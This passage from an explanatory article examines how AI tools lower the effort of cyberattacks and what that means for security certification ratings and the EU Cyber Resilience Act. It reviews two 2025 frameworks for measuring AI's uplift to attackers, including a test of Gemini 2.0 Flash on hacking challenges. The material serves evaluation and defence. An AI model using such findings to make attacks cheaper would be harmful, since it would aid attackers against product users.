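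A process that starts with new vulnerabilities can miss old ones that have become easier to exploit. Suppose an app passed at AVA_VAN.2 with a residual vulnerability rated at 12 points. If better tools then lower the rating to 8, the app would now fail, even though nobody has discovered or published anything new about it. Evaluators could catch this by rescoring the listed residual vulnerabilities every year. They would still miss attacks first rated two or more bands above the tested level, because the Swedish body doesn't ask evaluators to report those.

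The scoring rules may also change. CEN approved its specification for injection attacks for provisional use in October 2024, with validity initially limited to three years. The experts could change the points when that period ends. The international version is still a draft. GlobalPlatform's group lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an exploit, but O'Donoghue's presentation gives no rule for scoring it.

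Breier and Hou say a rating for a car should be reviewed when the design or the expected attackers change, when another key or security decision that needs protection is discovered, or when an attack on the same family of components is published. Cars can stay on the road for well over a decade, so Breier and Hou consider it safer to assume from the beginning that anyone repeating an attack will have instructions for it.

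#### Should testing ever stop?

Mayoral-Vilches thinks occasional reviews can't keep up with AI agents that find flaws. He criticizes the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products whose main obligations apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must show that a product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, subject to a risk assessment. They repeat the conformity assessment only if they modify the product substantially. An AI agent might find a serious flaw a week after the product goes on sale, and the certificate would then overstate the unchanged product's security. He proposes that AI agents test and defend products continuously, and tried such a defender on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. The defender contained attacks that fully compromised both machines without it.

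The Act is less static than this suggests, because it also requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates throughout a product's support period. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges these duties but argues that attackers will be faster than the updates. The test also covered only two robots, and his employer would benefit if the law required agents like its own.

Continuous testing would solve only part of the problem with attack potential. An agent can report that an attack works today, but someone still has to judge how much skill, time and access an outsider would need. An easier first step would be to state on the certificate when the rating was last scored and which AI tools the evaluators assumed attackers could use.

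### Measuring AI's effect on effort

Evaluators could adjust ratings more systematically if they knew which parts of an attack AI makes easier. Two proposals from 2025 try to measure this.

*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) divides an attack into four steps: researching the victim, preparing the malicious file or code, delivering it and exploiting the weakness. For each step, the analyst asks up to three questions and stops at the first yes.

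1. Is there a ready-made AI tool or model for this step? If so, the step scores 0.
2. Is there data for training one? If so, it scores 1.
3. Is there an automatic way to generate such data? If so, it scores 2, and if not, 3.

A vulnerability's overall score is the lowest score of any of its steps. The worked example, a flaw in the login page of a service-desk program, omits the last step and has an overall score of 0, which means the least effort.

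Mehra and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because they leave less room for disagreement than levels such as "proficient" and "expert". But taking the lowest score as the overall result is hard to justify. An attacker has to complete every step, so the hardest one may stop the attack even if the others are easy. An attack with scores of 0, 3, 3 and 3 gets the same result as one with four zeros. Mehra and colleagues argue that one easily automated step exposes the vulnerability as a whole, though they allow analysts to use a weighted average instead.

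The questions also became outdated quickly because they assume that an attacker without a ready-made tool will train a model for the task. General-purpose agents can now handle many such steps without special training, so the answer to the first question will often be yes and most scores will be 0. The method also assumes an attacker with unlimited resources and knowledge, which excludes much of what attack potential measures. Mehra and colleagues say that their design still needs testing against real data.

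Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, look for the hardest steps instead. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, compare their approach to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of goods, and the framework tracks the cost of a basket of attacks. It has four stages:

1. Choose typical attacks. The team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types, including phishing and malware.
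2. Find the bottlenecks, which are the steps that take attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. The team used records of past attacks and asked experts to estimate relative costs.
3. Test how well an AI model performs those steps, and compare its time, success rate and need for skilled help with those of people working without it.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score" that shows how much cheaper the model makes the attacks.

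The time AI saves an attacker depends on whether it speeds up the bottleneck. In a hypothetical attack, researching the victim takes 2 hours, finding and exploiting a flaw takes 300, and delivering the attack takes 8. Removing 90% of the research would save less than 2 hours, while removing 90% of the work on the flaw would save 270. *Graph of Effort* would give both cases a score of 0 if ready-made tools exist.

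The published test does not reach the fourth stage. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 hacking challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate on exploiting vulnerabilities was only 6.25%. These results don't measure savings in hours or money, and the model is now long out of date. Anthropic's and Mozilla's reports of April 2026 suggest that finding flaws, previously a bottleneck, has since become much easier.

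Savings in hours would be more useful to certifiers, who could convert them into points. At 40 hours a week, the 310-hour attack takes almost eight weeks and scores 7 for time in the general table. If the AI saves 270 of those hours, the attack takes one week and scores 1. The evaluator would still have to decide whether the person using the AI needs to be an expert.
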